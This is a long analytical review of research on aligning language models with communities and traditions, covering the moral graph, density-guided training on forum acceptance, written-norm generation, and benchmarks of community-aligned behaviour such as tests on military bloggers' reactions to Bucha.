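A model that serves many faiths cannot assert that one of them is true. A Muslim participant could have asked just as sincerely for ChatGPT to treat Christianity as false, and no single model could satisfy both participants. But a model could follow both of their cards by helping each user with their own religion. The girl in the scenario was a Christian, so the card would at least have led ChatGPT to help her live as one.

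Participants also had some control, since they could ask for changes to a card before accepting it. The woman's control was limited in practice, however. She twice explained what was wrong with the card, and both times GPT-4 explained why it should not worry her. On average, people whose first replies were ideological felt as well represented as everyone else, though the average could hide a few believers who felt misrepresented.

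Some believers would not see the translation as a loss. In Christian Ethics Today (2026), a believer describes bringing values such as love, truth-telling and empathy to work instead of creeds, and finds the same values in other faiths and in people with no faith. That person might have accepted the card without reservation. But they had translated their own faith and could defend the result to other Christians, whereas GPT-4 translated for the woman, and she objected.

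The leading value partly fits her story, which was about growing in her faith. But she grew by following what she took the Bible to teach, and never mentioned her conscience. Christians have argued for centuries about how far personal conscience can depart from scripture or the teaching of a church. A value that stresses conscience favors one side of that argument, and in this trial people of any religion or none could vote on it.

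The defence justifies keeping ChatGPT from preaching, but it doesn't justify recording the woman's belief inaccurately. The card makes her appear to have agreed. The researchers could have recorded that she thinks God forbids abortion to everyone, and added that ChatGPT would not adopt this view because it serves people of other faiths. They would then have rejected her view openly, and she or her church could have challenged the reason.

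### What 89% of participants agreed to

Klingefjord and colleagues describe their 89% figure both as the share of participants who thought their value was placed fairly in the graph and as the share who endorsed the wiser value over their own.

The difference matters a lot for a religion that claims to be true for everyone, though it may not matter much for a question about homework. The woman could think it fair that "Religious Adherence" ranked below "Faith-anchored personal growth", since other participants had voted that way, and still believe that the winning value was mistaken. Religious minorities accept this kind of result whenever they lose an election. If she had instead endorsed the winning value over her own, she would have changed her mind in one short online session about how much authority scripture has over conscience.

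The claim about robustness depends on the stronger reading. The researchers conclude that most people who began with an ideological reply were impressed by the winning value in their branch, and that the graph therefore provides a buffer against ideology. But they don't report results for those people separately. If all 500 participants answered, about 55 did not agree even that their value's position was fair, and many of the most committed believers could be among them. Participants also saw their value's neighbours in the graph when they answered, and these may not have included the winning value.

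The researchers also rely on the stronger reading when they discuss AI systems that reason better than people. They suggest that such a system could add its own values and arrows to a moral graph, and that people could check these additions. They base this partly on the fact that participants endorsed values that others had judged wiser. But people can accept a ranking as fair without being able to judge the reasoning behind it.

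### What the method takes from Taylor

The method's definition of a value comes from Taylor, so his work is a good test of the interview. According to *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, his term "strong evaluation" first appeared in a 1976 paper, "Responsibility for Self", which he later revised as "What is Human Agency?". In Taylor's account, someone who simply weighs her desires picks the holiday she wants more. A strong evaluator also asks whether a desire is noble or base, and what kind of person she would be if she acted on it.

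Klingefjord and colleagues use this idea when they exclude merely instrumental criteria and describe meaningful choices as those where some options seem higher or nobler than others. The woman fits the description well, because she looked back on what she had wanted as a student and judged it selfish.

In *Sources of the Self* (1989), however, Taylor adds that people experience the standards behind such judgments as independent of their own desires and choices, and use those standards to judge their desires. The woman sees the commandment this way. A values card cannot record that independence, because it defines a value as a set of things a person attends to.

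In *Morality, Identity, and Historical Explanation*, Calhoun recommends Taylor's work to sociologists and argues that avoiding moral discourse in the name of science has impoverished their understanding of identity. The interview has a similar problem, because GPT-4 asked the woman how the Bible made her feel but never asked whether she had understood it correctly.

Taylor also thinks that putting a value into words can change it, because our interpretations of ourselves are part of who we are. The method allows for this, and the Meaning Alignment Institute reports that 71% of participants said the process clarified their thinking. But if words shape a value, it matters who supplies them. The woman talked about souls, murder and false gods, but GPT-4 supplied most of the wording on the card.

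The method's biggest omission is other people. In *The Ethics of Authenticity*, Taylor (1991) argues that we need exchanges with people who matter to us to learn the languages in which we define ourselves, which include art, gesture and love. *Sources of the Self* makes the stronger claim that a self exists only among partners in conversation. GPT-4 was a conversation partner of a kind, but it did not share the woman's faith and had no stake in her decision. People from her church could have asked about the fear she felt as a student, quoted another passage or told her she was wrong about other religions. She might then have changed her mind or learned to defend her view better.

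A network of values could include conversations among peers. Levine, in *is a network a good representation of a person's moral worldview?*, describes asking people to list moral ideas they endorse and mark which ones are closely related. They then explain the resulting diagram to their peers and modify it as they talk. Each diagram still belongs to one person, but that person draws the connections and discusses them with others. In the moral graph, GPT-4 proposes the connections and participants vote on them separately.

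The arrows come from Taylor's idea of moral learning as an "epistemic gain", in which a new view corrects an error or omission in the old one. The woman described a real example in her interview, when she moved from putting herself first to following what she thinks the Bible teaches and considered this an improvement. But she received a card only for the view she ended up with, so no arrow could represent the change. The arrows in her branch depended instead on stories about fictional people.

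### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues (2025) place the method in a larger programme. The group includes the moral graph's three designers, as well as Zhi-Xuan and Gabriel. They want AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value", which have enough structure to separate values and norms from passing tastes, slogans and addictions, and to represent the reasons behind those values and norms. They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without deciding what they should say.

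Much of the case against aligning AI to preferences is communitarian. Suppose one group puts free speech first and another puts protection from harmful speech first. If a system records only the two rankings, a disagreement with reasons on both sides looks like a difference in taste. Preferences also leave out the social rules that give an action its meaning. Applause is how an audience shows appreciation, for example, so it would be odd to explain it by saying each person privately enjoys clapping. And people make decisions by asking what their role requires, or what "we" should do.

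This fits the woman's way of speaking much better than her card does. Edelman and colleagues discuss one view on which a norm differs from other rules because the relevant community practises or accepts it. They also describe AI agents that learn norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain. If every boat in a fishing village stays in harbour on Sundays, although the crews need the money, an agent could infer a rule against Sunday fishing. It would attribute that rule to the village, without needing to find that each sailor dislikes fishing on Sundays.

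A model like this could treat the ban on abortion as a norm of the woman's church, which answers part of the objection. But it would identify the norm by whether the community accepts it, and she presumably thinks God's law would bind Christians even if they all stopped accepting it. The system would treat her claim as a fact about a group instead of about one person, and would still not consider whether the claim is true. It may not be reasonable for a developer serving many faiths to go further than that.

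When norms conflict, Edelman and colleagues suggest asking which ones people could justify to each other. In their example, an AI moderator bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur as part of their identity, and it should recognise that its rule fails this test. The approach protects a community's practice when its members can explain it to outsiders. It offers less to the woman, whose argument depends on a scripture that many outsiders don't accept.

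Their main example for values is still the moral graph, but their description of its religious participants does not fit her. They write that people who first wanted an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" turned out on reflection to care about trusted mentors and a personal relationship with faith and conscience. That may be true of others, but she mentioned neither mentors nor conscience, and she still called other religions false at the end.

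They also warn that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to distinguish what users would have said themselves from suggestions they accepted. They are criticizing methods that store values as plain text, but the warning applies equally to the feelings of loyalty and blessing on the woman's card.

One of their open questions is whether AI systems can learn what counts as good reasoning in settings such as law and peer review, where people argue by shared standards. GPT-4 would have needed a similar ability to discuss the reasoning in the woman's argument about the commandment, and people who knew her tradition would have needed a way to correct GPT-4's mistakes.

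## Training a model on what an online community accepts

In the moral graph interview, people put their values into words. Members of an online community also reveal their standards without being interviewed, by welcoming some replies, ignoring others and voting some down. Gerard and Volkova (2026) train language models on this behaviour in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*. They want a model to follow community norms, the standards of acceptable speech or conduct that members apply to one another, without anyone having to rate its answers. Their main trial uses forums for people with eating disorders, where outside annotators could misjudge replies and asking members to rate them could cause distress.

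*CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to tune models on a community's own posts. It tuned one model on 4.7 million tweets from Democrats and another on 4.7 million from Republicans. The two models predicted with 97% accuracy which party's supporters would rate a public figure or social group more highly in a national survey. Both were tuned on whatever the users posted, whereas Gerard and Volkova try to teach a model which replies a community welcomes.

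### From accepted replies to training pairs

The method starts with a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns each text into a list of hundreds of numbers. These numbers act as coordinates, placing texts with similar meanings close together. Gerard and Volkova expect the replies that a community accepts to cluster together and those it rejects to fall in emptier regions.

They first collect accepted replies, judging acceptance by upvotes and discussion depth on Reddit, replies and retweets on Twitter, and likes and reposts on VKontakte, a Russian social network. They don't give a cutoff for any of these signs, and some are ambiguous, since a reply on Twitter may be a rebuke.

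What a community welcomes depends on the situation, so the method compares a new reply only with replies to similar posts. For a post *h*, it finds the 150 most similar earlier posts and takes the accepted replies to them, a set called *B(h)*. The density at a candidate reply's position *x* is its average closeness to those replies, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log p(x \mid h, c) \propto \log\left(\frac{1}{|B(h)|}\sum_{j \in B(h)} K_\sigma(x, x_j)\right)$$

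Here *c* is the community and *x<sub>j</sub>* is the position of an accepted reply. *K* measures closeness. In its usual form it is

$$K_\sigma(x, x_j) = e^{-\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

which equals 1 when two replies coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The researchers set σ, which controls how quickly it falls, from the median distance between points.

Suppose a member of a support forum writes that she has skipped meals all day, and that the density is calculated from three accepted replies instead of 150, with σ = 1. A sympathetic candidate reply lies at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1 from them, which give closeness values of 0.88, 0.61 and 0.61, with an average of 0.70. A lecture on daily calorie needs lies at distances of 2, 2 and 3, which give values of 0.14, 0.14 and 0.01, with an average of 0.09. The sympathetic reply has the higher density, so the method records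 it as the preferred reply in the pair.

The last step is direct preference optimisation, the training method described in the first section. It makes the model more likely to produce the preferred reply relative to the other one. The training is the same as with human comparisons, except that the density score, rather than an annotator, determines which reply is preferred.

A ranking always produces a winner, even if both candidates are bad. Gerard and Volkova give an example from their training data, in which a member discusses buying semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, from pharmacies that mix their own. One candidate asked whether there was really a shortage of the drug. The other explained the keto diet, and the method ranked it higher. Neither was close to anything the community had accepted in a similar discussion, so the order was practically arbitrary.

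### Does density track what members prefer?

To check the score, Gerard and Volkova used a dataset of paired replies from Reddit, a site made up of thousands of communities called subreddits. For each pair, the dataset records which reply members voted higher. The researchers estimated density without looking at the votes, then predicted the winners of pairs they had set aside. These are the percentages they predicted correctly, where guessing would score 50:

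| Subreddit | Density across all posts | Density across similar posts | Model trained on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 60 | 72 | 74 |
| r/askhr | 68 | 71 | 75 |
| r/asksciencefiction | 49 | 65 | 72 |
| r/asksocialscience | 59 | 64 | 80 |
| r/changemyview | 57 | 61 | 68 |
| r/askbaking | 53 | 60 | 65 |
| r/askculinary | 51 | 57 | 72 |

The density score clearly contains some information about what members prefer, and comparing replies to similar posts helped in every subreddit, but the score still got between 28% and 43% of the pairs wrong.

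The score's predictions were more accurate where the votes were more lopsided, significantly so in four of the seven subreddits. Gerard and Volkova argue that a fixed bias in the score would not produce this pattern, but it could. If voters like longer replies and the score is also biased towards them, its predictions will be most accurate where voters agree most.

A more basic limitation is that the replies used to estimate density included the losers of earlier pairs as well as the winners, so the score measured how typical a reply was of the whole dataset. The test found that typical replies tend to win votes, but a losing reply may just be the less popular of two good ones. To learn where rejected replies lie, the researchers would need to include replies that moderators removed.

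They also trained models on pairs of replies ranked by density, and the models came to favour the replies members had voted higher. This training recovered what Gerard and Volkova call a substantial fraction of the accuracy of models trained on the votes themselves. Repeating this with four other base models changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how much a model can learn from votes. In *VASTU*, they tested whether models could tell highly upvoted comments from ordinary ones, using 2016 and 2017 data from 15 subreddits. The best models they trained reached an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. General-purpose models given only instructions reached at most 0.62, and with simple instructions they missed over 80% of the comments that members valued. These models tended to overlook inside references, casual humour and personal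 experience.

This supports training on a community's own behaviour. However, one model trained on all 15 subreddits scored 0.73, almost as high as the average of 0.74 for models trained on one subreddit each. The combined model had more data, which may have helped it, but much of what these models learned was probably what Reddit users like in general.

### Trials in support forums and on VKontakte

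Gerard and Volkova then applied the method where they had no recorded preferences. They used about 9.2 million posts from eating disorder communities on Reddit, 1.6 million from specialised forums and 43,000 from Twitter. To try another language and subject, they added 8.3 million posts from Russian-language communities on VKontakte that document an ongoing conflict.

They compared the trained model with three alternatives: a model with no community training, a model shown examples of the community's posts in its instructions, and a model fine-tuned to reproduce those posts. The judges were three language models, GPT-5-nano, Claude-4.5-Haiku and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Each judged every comparison three times, looking at whether a reply suited the context and whether it sounded like the community. These are the percentages of comparisons that the density-trained model won:

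| Community | Against no community training | Against examples in the instructions | Against fine-tuning on posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4 | 65.8 | 53.8 |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1 | 66.3 | 56.9 |
| Conflict, VKontakte | 80.7 | 59.9 | 55.3 |

The last column matters most because it shows what the density ranking adds to ordinary training on the same posts. The advantage is only 4 to 8 points over an even split. Most of the improvement over an untrained model seems to come from learning how members write. Gerard and Volkova give the Reddit figure in that column as 58.8% in their text and don't explain why it differs from the table.

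Human experts checked the language models' judgements on 200 examples, 50 from each community. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, and the models' combined verdict matched the expert majority 78% of the time. That is reasonable for such a subjective task, but with margins this small, even a slight bias shared by the models could matter. The researchers do not report win rates based on the experts' choices. They did not ask community members to judge the replies, although members would know best whether a reply belonged there.

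### Writing the norms out instead

A density score doesn't show a member which norm a reply broke. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train one model to write out the norms that apply to a situation. A second model, which they leave unchanged, receives these norms before it answers. When a user asks for advice about sunscreen, for example, the first model may supply a local expectation about modest clothing, and the second can then mention suitable clothes.

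The training data began with 610 statements of cultural norms from existing collections, covering 124 countries and regions. A language model turned the statements into scenarios in which someone follows the norm, breaks it, or has yet to act. The norm generator learned to state the norm behind each scenario. The method can also record reasons for norms, but only 240 of the 1,290 training examples include one.

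The researchers tested the system on 483 questions from SafeWorld, a benchmark of cultural and legal norms. They used two measures. Coverage is the share of answers that contain at least one claim matching the benchmark's reference norm. Faithfulness is the average share of an answer's claims about norms that match it. These are the results with the same small model writing the answers:

| Method | Coverage (%) | Faithfulness (%) |
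|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| Fine-tuning the answering model | 58.8 | 39.1 |
| Adding norms from an untrained generator | 72.7 | 43.4 |
| Adding norms from the trained generator | 76.8 | 53.2 |

The results support writing out norms more strongly than they support this particular training. Writing norms out produced most of the gain in coverage, even with an untrained generator. Some of the gain may reflect the generator's greater knowledge, since it was about twice the size of the answering model. When two people checked answers to 50 of the questions, an untrained generator that had seen three examples scored slightly higher than the trained one on both measures, though the difference was too small to be reliable.

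The source of the reference norms also matters. For *SafeWorld*, Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-turbo write 100 guidelines for each of the 50 most populous countries, and later more for regions and ethnic groups. Language models, including GPT-4-turbo, checked the guidelines against web sources and what the models had learned in training, and local annotators did a final check. *SafeWorld* also measures coverage more strictly when a question involves several norms, because it measures how many of them an answer mentions, whereas Zhang and colleagues require only one match.

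A high score means that an answer agrees with a language model's account of a country, which some people from that country have approved. Zhang and colleagues say their measures assess "reference alignment rather than community endorsement". A country is also a very loose community in the communitarian sense. Saying that people in Iran or Brazil expect something leaves out which of them expect it and which dispute it.

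A clear advantage of written norms is that people can read them and object. Zhang and colleagues recommend letting users contest a norm or decline advice based on it. A member of an eating disorder forum who disliked the density-trained model's replies would have no written norm to dispute, only a collection of earlier posts.

### What acceptance captures

Acceptance nevertheless reflects communal life more closely than any of the data collected in the earlier projects. Members produce it together by responding to each other over months or years. A running joke or a way of greeting newcomers becomes normal because other people take it up, and nobody could have reported it as a private preference beforehand. This answers the part of the communitarian objection about people giving their views alone.

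Training on what a community accepts also picks up norms that its members never write down. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *The Language of Approval*, studied 11 million posts in 100 subreddits and found that posts which opened up a broad discussion did better than narrow requests for help, and that clear writing also helped. The written rules they examined were mostly about civility and formatting and covered neither of these. A constitution based on those rules would have missed much of what members reward.

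However, the density formula still adds up individual replies. Each accepted reply among the neighbours counts once, whoever wrote it, so people who post a lot have more influence than people who mostly read. The formula also favours typical replies. An unusually perceptive reply may resemble nothing before it and fall in a sparse region, along with spam. In MacIntyre's account, traditions develop partly through members who see that the usual answer is wrong, and this method would tend to train a model away from such members' replies.

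The score also doesn't record why members welcomed a reply, which may be because it was accurate, because it was kind, or because a popular member wrote it. Replies welcomed for these different reasons can lie close together on the map. When a new situation involves some of these qualities but not others, the trained model has no way to determine which one mattered.

### Who shapes what a community accepts

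Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that acceptance reflects moderators, platform design and unequal power as well as members' views. Moderators decide which posts survive to be counted. Traditions do have authorities who correct mistakes, so a communitarian could accept this if moderators apply the standards of the practice, as a historian might when removing an unsupported answer. But the density score doesn't distinguish these moderators from ones who simply control the forum.

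Moderation can also widen the range of views people express. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) cites evidence that removing abuse makes members less afraid of attack, and so more willing to share opinions. But moderators might also delete criticism of themselves. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) found that for every removed post or comment that mentioned moderators, the average community removed 102 that didn't. This is mildly reassuring, but posts about moderators are probably rare anyway.

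A platform's design affects how people vote. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Sean Taylor ran a randomised experiment on a news discussion site. According to MIT News, they altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. Positive ratings made further positive ratings 32% more likely and led to herding, whereas readers tended to correct undeserved negative ones. A reply can therefore look like the community's choice partly because the first few readers liked it and the site displayed their votes.

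An AI system that relies on popular posts can add to this effect. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) examined 30,000 responses from Reddit Answers, a search tool that summarises Reddit discussions. The tool strongly favoured comments that were already prominent, and its summaries used much less first-person language than the comments they drew on. Reddit Answers doesn't use the density method, but a model trained with that method could create a similar feedback loop if it posted in a forum. Members would reply to its posts, and the next round of training might count those posts as accepted.

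The people who remain in a community can also differ from those who have left. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of a subreddit about Britain's departure from the EU, found that the users who stayed were the most resistant to changing their opinions. A model trained on what they accept would learn their views rather than those of the people who left. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023), a theoretical study, describes how a community can lose members when a platform restricts their speech and they move to a competitor. If the remaining members have settled on harmful norms, the model will reproduce those too.

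Members can revise a community norm by behaving differently, which is one of the method's attractions. But the model keeps the old norm until someone retrains it, and a minority can't shift the density much without changing what most people post. A group that coordinates its votes could shift the density faster.

### Did the members agree to this?

Someone who clicks "like" on a reply has not agreed to help train a model that writes similar ones, and Gerard and Volkova warn against treating acceptance as consent. They used public posts, worked with clinicians and had approval from an ethics board for the wider study, but they do not report asking the communities for permission.

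They also suggest that learning from existing behaviour avoids "the ethical pitfalls of explicit annotation, including consent issues". It does spare people from rating distressing material. But members still have an interest in what happens to their posts, and the researchers avoided consent issues mainly by not raising the question. Their recommendations are stricter, calling for consultation before anyone deploys such a model in a mental health forum and for a way to opt out where possible. Without community consent and oversight, they say, the method should remain a tool for analysis.

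Members might well refuse. Goyal and colleagues report that when Reddit launched its search tool, some users dismissed it as worthless, and one asked whether the point of the site wasn't to talk to real people. The people who comment on such announcements may not be typical, but the question applies even more to a support forum. In one example from Gerard and Volkova, the trained model tells someone who is about to binge that it is proud of them. Another member who said this might have been through the same thing. The model has learned that the community accepts such replies, but it can't offer the fellowship that makes them valuable.

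## Testing whether tuned models learn a community's outlook

A good test of whether a tuned model has learned a community's outlook is how it handles questions its training data don't answer. A model trained on replies the community has accepted can do well by imitating them, but members of a tradition also have to deal with new cases. If a tradition is an argument carried on over generations, as MacIntyre holds, then learning it includes being able to continue it. For example, the Talmud doesn't cover whether someone may talk to a smart speaker on the Sabbath, but people who have learned Jewish law know which older rulings bear on the question and how to argue from them.

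Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*. They aligned small language models with a community, removed the models' knowledge of one event, and compared the models' reactions to that event with what the community had posted about it. They mainly studied Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers on Telegram, a messaging platform. They also studied how conservative and liberal Americans on Twitter reacted to the September 2024 presidential debate.

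### What the bloggers posted

Gerard and colleagues wanted to measure a community's epistemic stance, meaning its usual way of responding when facts are incomplete or disputed. For example, one community may demand evidence, while another defers to officials or looks for a hidden cause.

The test used two events from the war in Ukraine: the bombing of the Mariupol theatre in March 2022 and the massacre of civilians in Bucha, which came to light that April after Russian troops withdrew. Experts sorted some posts about each event into types of response, with a separate list of types for each community, and GPT-4 labelled the rest. On Bucha, 66.5% of the Russian posts treated the massacre as staged, and 28.6% relied on official denials or the lack of formal proof. The most common Ukrainian response, at 43.1%, was to point to visible evidence such as bodies and wrecked homes.

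### Removing an event from a model

The researchers aligned the models in three ways. The first used a system prompt, a standing instruction that told the model it was a Russian military blogger with a pro-Russian perspective. The second put the same instruction before each question, and the third fine-tuned the model on posts from before the event.

The models had probably read about Bucha in their original training, so the researchers suppressed that knowledge with a method called scalar attention module intervention. They ran 100 texts about the event and 100 about related events through the model and recorded how it represented them internally. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction that marks the event:

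$$v_e = \bar{r}_{\text{event}} - \bar{r}_{\text{related}}$$

They then looked at the model's attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. They found the heads whose output pointed most closely in this direction and scaled that output down to zero or almost zero.

To check the removal, they questioned a model about Bucha before and after. These are the percentages it got right:

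| Question type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a missing fact | 92.3 | 1.3 |
| Naming the town from a paraphrase | 87.6 | 3.2 |
| Naming the town from indirect or trick questions | 91.8 | 4.8 |

The model still answered 98% of questions on unrelated facts correctly. When asked what happened in Bucha in 2022, it described a town in Austria with an old castle.

These are strong results, although Gerard and colleagues say they can't guarantee that nothing remained elsewhere in the model. The larger problem is that they set out to remove only facts about Bucha. The model still contained information about the war, about earlier accusations against Russian troops and probably about how Russian bloggers had answered them. The test prompts described the event without naming it, for instance as Western media reports of alleged crimes by Russian troops in a Ukrainian town. The removal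 makes it unlikely that the models were using stored facts about Bucha, but they could still draw on information about similar events.

### How close the models came

Another language model sorted the answers into the same types of response. On a sample of 600 answers, it matched human labels fairly well (an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). The researchers then compared the model's mix of responses with the community's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

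$$D(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}, \qquad M_k = \frac{P_k+Q_k}{2}$$

Here *P<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the community's posts that give response *k*, and *Q<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the model's answers that do. The divergence is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no type of response in common. The last column below averages all six combinations of event and community:

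| Condition | Russians on Bucha | Ukrainians on Bucha | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the event kept | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| System prompt | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Instruction before each question | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Aligned with the opposing community | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Not aligned | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Fine-tuning came closest after the removal, but the prompts were only about 0.02 behind on average. For liberals reacting to the debate, the system prompt came slightly closer than fine-tuning (0.08 against 0.09). The researchers found a similar pattern on Bucha in six models with one to eight billion parameters, all very small by current standards.

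They also had models answer each prompt five times and used entropy to measure how much the type of response varied. Five answers that split four to one have an entropy of 0.72 bits. For Ukrainian bloggers on Bucha, the fine-tuned model averaged 0.65 bits and the prompted models about 0.7. The model aligned with the opposing community averaged 1.23 bits, and the unaligned model 1.57.

### A disposition or a stereotype?

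Gerard and colleagues conclude that the models have learned stable, community-specific ways of handling uncertainty. But the models could instead be imitating what they associate with a label. The label "Russian military blogger", for example, suggests someone who will call an accusation a Western fake, and a model can produce that response without having learned how the bloggers weigh evidence.

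The researchers tried to rule out mimicry by assuming that a prompted model without the facts would fail to reproduce the community's pattern. But such a model could still reproduce it by relying on a stereotype, as people do most when they know little else.

The controls can't distinguish a learned outlook from a stereotype either. The unaligned model shows that alignment changes the answers, and the model aligned with the opposing community shows that the choice of community matters. But a model that simply called every accusation staged would have a divergence of 0.19 from the Russian posts on Bucha by the formula above, much better than either control and not far behind the prompted models. Its entropy would be zero, so it would also look more stable than any model in the study.

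The fine-tuned model's 0.11 is better than this caricature, and is the best evidence that a model learned something from the bloggers' posts. The prompted results are weaker evidence because a one-sentence instruction contains nothing about how the bloggers reason, so whatever the model knew about them came from its original training. The researchers also checked their prompt's wording against human-labelled posts on Bucha and Mariupol, the same two events they used in the test.

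A more demanding study could fine-tune a model on a community that its earlier training data didn't cover, then test it on an event where the members reacted out of character. If Russian bloggers had blamed their own commanders for such an event, and a model fine-tuned on their earlier posts had given the same response, a stereotype would be a poor explanation for the match.

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *STEER-BENCH*, had 13 models answer multiple-choice questions from the perspective of subreddits in 30 contrasting pairs, such as r/Parenting and r/Childfree. Most models did better with examples of the community's views on the same topic than with the subreddit's name alone, but two Claude models did best with just the name, presumably because they had already learned the subreddits' reputations in training. The best models answered about 65% of questions correctly. Examples in the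 prompt also usually worked better than fine-tuning; one model scored 60.7% with examples and 56.5% after fine-tuning. However, GPT-4o wrote both the examples and the correct answers from samples of real comments, so the examples may partly have taught the models GPT-4o's interpretation of each community.

### Getting the mix right but not the occasion

Matching a community's overall mix of responses is easier for a model than choosing the response a particular event calls for. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) tested the two separately in *Handle with CARE*. They collected 9,947 popular comments from 207 subreddits on news articles about COVID-19, and had two versions of Google's Gemini write a comment on each article. They first gave the models no information about the subreddit, then its name, and finally its name, its self-description and an instruction to reason step by step.

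About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic. The models were sarcastic 35% to 37% of the time without any information, and about 22% of the time with the fullest instructions. But they hardly improved at matching the tone of the real comments on a given article. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 41% to 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 36% to 38%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the models could match the overall rate of sarcasm but couldn't predict what would provoke it.

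With the fullest instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the tone of 71 subreddits better than it had with no information, but it matched 103 worse. Wen and colleagues didn't fine-tune any models, so a model trained on each subreddit might have done better. Their results are still a reason not to read too much into a good overall match, which is most of what Gerard and colleagues measured.

A model that reacted to each event as the bloggers did would also share their mistakes. The massacre in Bucha happened, but in a test against the Russian posts, a model that accepted the evidence would score badly and one that called the massacre staged would score well. Members of a tradition can correct one another's mistakes, but when responses are scored by how often members gave them, the most common response is correct by definition.

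### CommunityBench

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) covered far more communities, with 12,149 test instances from 6,919 of them. It tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Grok-4, and gave each one a written profile of the community rather than tuning the models.

Each community in this test is a subreddit. GPT-4o wrote the profiles by summarising a subreddit's 50 most upvoted posts as shared values and the top comments in a discussion as a style of talking. To derive the "norms", Lin and Wei selected about four comments on each post that differed in mood and popularity, and treated each comment's share of the upvotes as the community's preference for it.

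Suppose someone on a baking forum posts about a flat loaf and gets four replies: a diagnosis, a joke, some encouragement and a suggestion to buy bread instead. The benchmark has four tasks:

- In preference identification, the model picks the reply that the forum liked best.
- In preference distribution prediction, it estimates how the upvotes divided, such as 50%, 27%, 14% and 9%.
- In community-consistent generation, it writes its own reply to the post. Three language models then judge whether this or another model's reply fits the forum's profile better.
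- In community identification, it sees the post, the replies and their shares of the votes, and has to choose the right forum from several profiles.

| Task and measure | Best score | Median of 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Preference identification (% correct) | 40.3 (DeepSeek-V3) | 35.7 |
| Preference distribution (% with the right top reply) | 34.5 (Grok-4) | 29.6 |
| Preference distribution (rank correlation) | 0.17 (Grok-4) | 0.08 |
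| Community identification (% correct) | 84.3 (GPT-4o) | 60.9 |
| Community-consistent generation (Elo score) | 812 (DeepSeek-R1) | 88 |

Guessing among four replies would be right 25% of the time, so the models showed only slight knowledge of what each community preferred. They were much better at naming the community, but mainly because they could recognize it from the topic. A model can tell that a question about dough comes from a baking forum without knowing how bakers treat beginners. When Lin and Wei hid the vote shares, GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy at naming the community and DeepSeek-V3 kept 94%.

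DeepSeek-R1 was the best at writing like a community but the worst at identifying one, scoring 29.2%. It also found the top reply in only 9.6% of the distribution tasks. These results could mean that a model can imitate a community's style without learning its outlook, especially since Lin and Wei told the judges to consider only style and tone. But they also limited every output to 1,024 tokens (word fragments). DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, so some of its low scores may come from unfinished answers.

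Accuracy was lower for small subreddits than for popular ones. Many traditions have few members online, so accuracy for them would probably be lower than these averages suggest.

### A norm or a popular reply?

All four replies to the baker may be acceptable on the forum, in which case the votes show which was most popular, not what the forum's norms are. The joke may win because visitors who never bake enjoyed it. Lin and Wei do not report how well a subreddit's own members can pick the winner, so it is hard to know how much of the models' failure is due to ignorance and how much to luck in the voting.

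The method for estimating votes adds another problem. Reddit shows only a comment's net score, so a comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes looks the same as one with 100 and 95. Lin and Wei point this out, and estimate the missing numbers from the upvote ratio of the whole post. If 90% of the votes on the post are upvotes, a comment with a net score of 80 counts as 90 up and 10 down. But they apply the same ratio to every comment under the post, so the two comments in their example would still get identical estimates, even though one split voters almost evenly and the other drew few votes.

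The benchmark's target is therefore closer to the average approval of whoever voted than to a shared norm. Lin and Wei accept that votes are a proxy, and suggest adding moderation logs or evidence of whether people follow the rules. Either would better reflect what a community forbids.

The benchmark also averages fewer than two instances per subreddit, so it can't show whether a model applies one community's norms consistently across cases. To test that, researchers would need many new cases from the same community and members who could judge whether the model's answer was good by their standards, even if it wasn't the answer most of them would have given first.

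### Predicting individuals

Lin and Wei also claim that aligning a model with communities helps it predict individuals, whom they treat as combinations of community identities. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on their data about community preferences and tested it on survey answers from more than 30 countries, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compiled for *SocioBench*. The model reads a description of a real respondent, such as a 31-year-old Australian woman with a partner and no religion, and has to predict her answer. The fine-tuned model was consistently more accurate than a model given only the description.

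The task is hard. Wang and colleagues found that models usually get 30% to 40% of answers right, compared with 22% for guessing. Qwen2.5-7B got 33% before Lin and Wei trained it.

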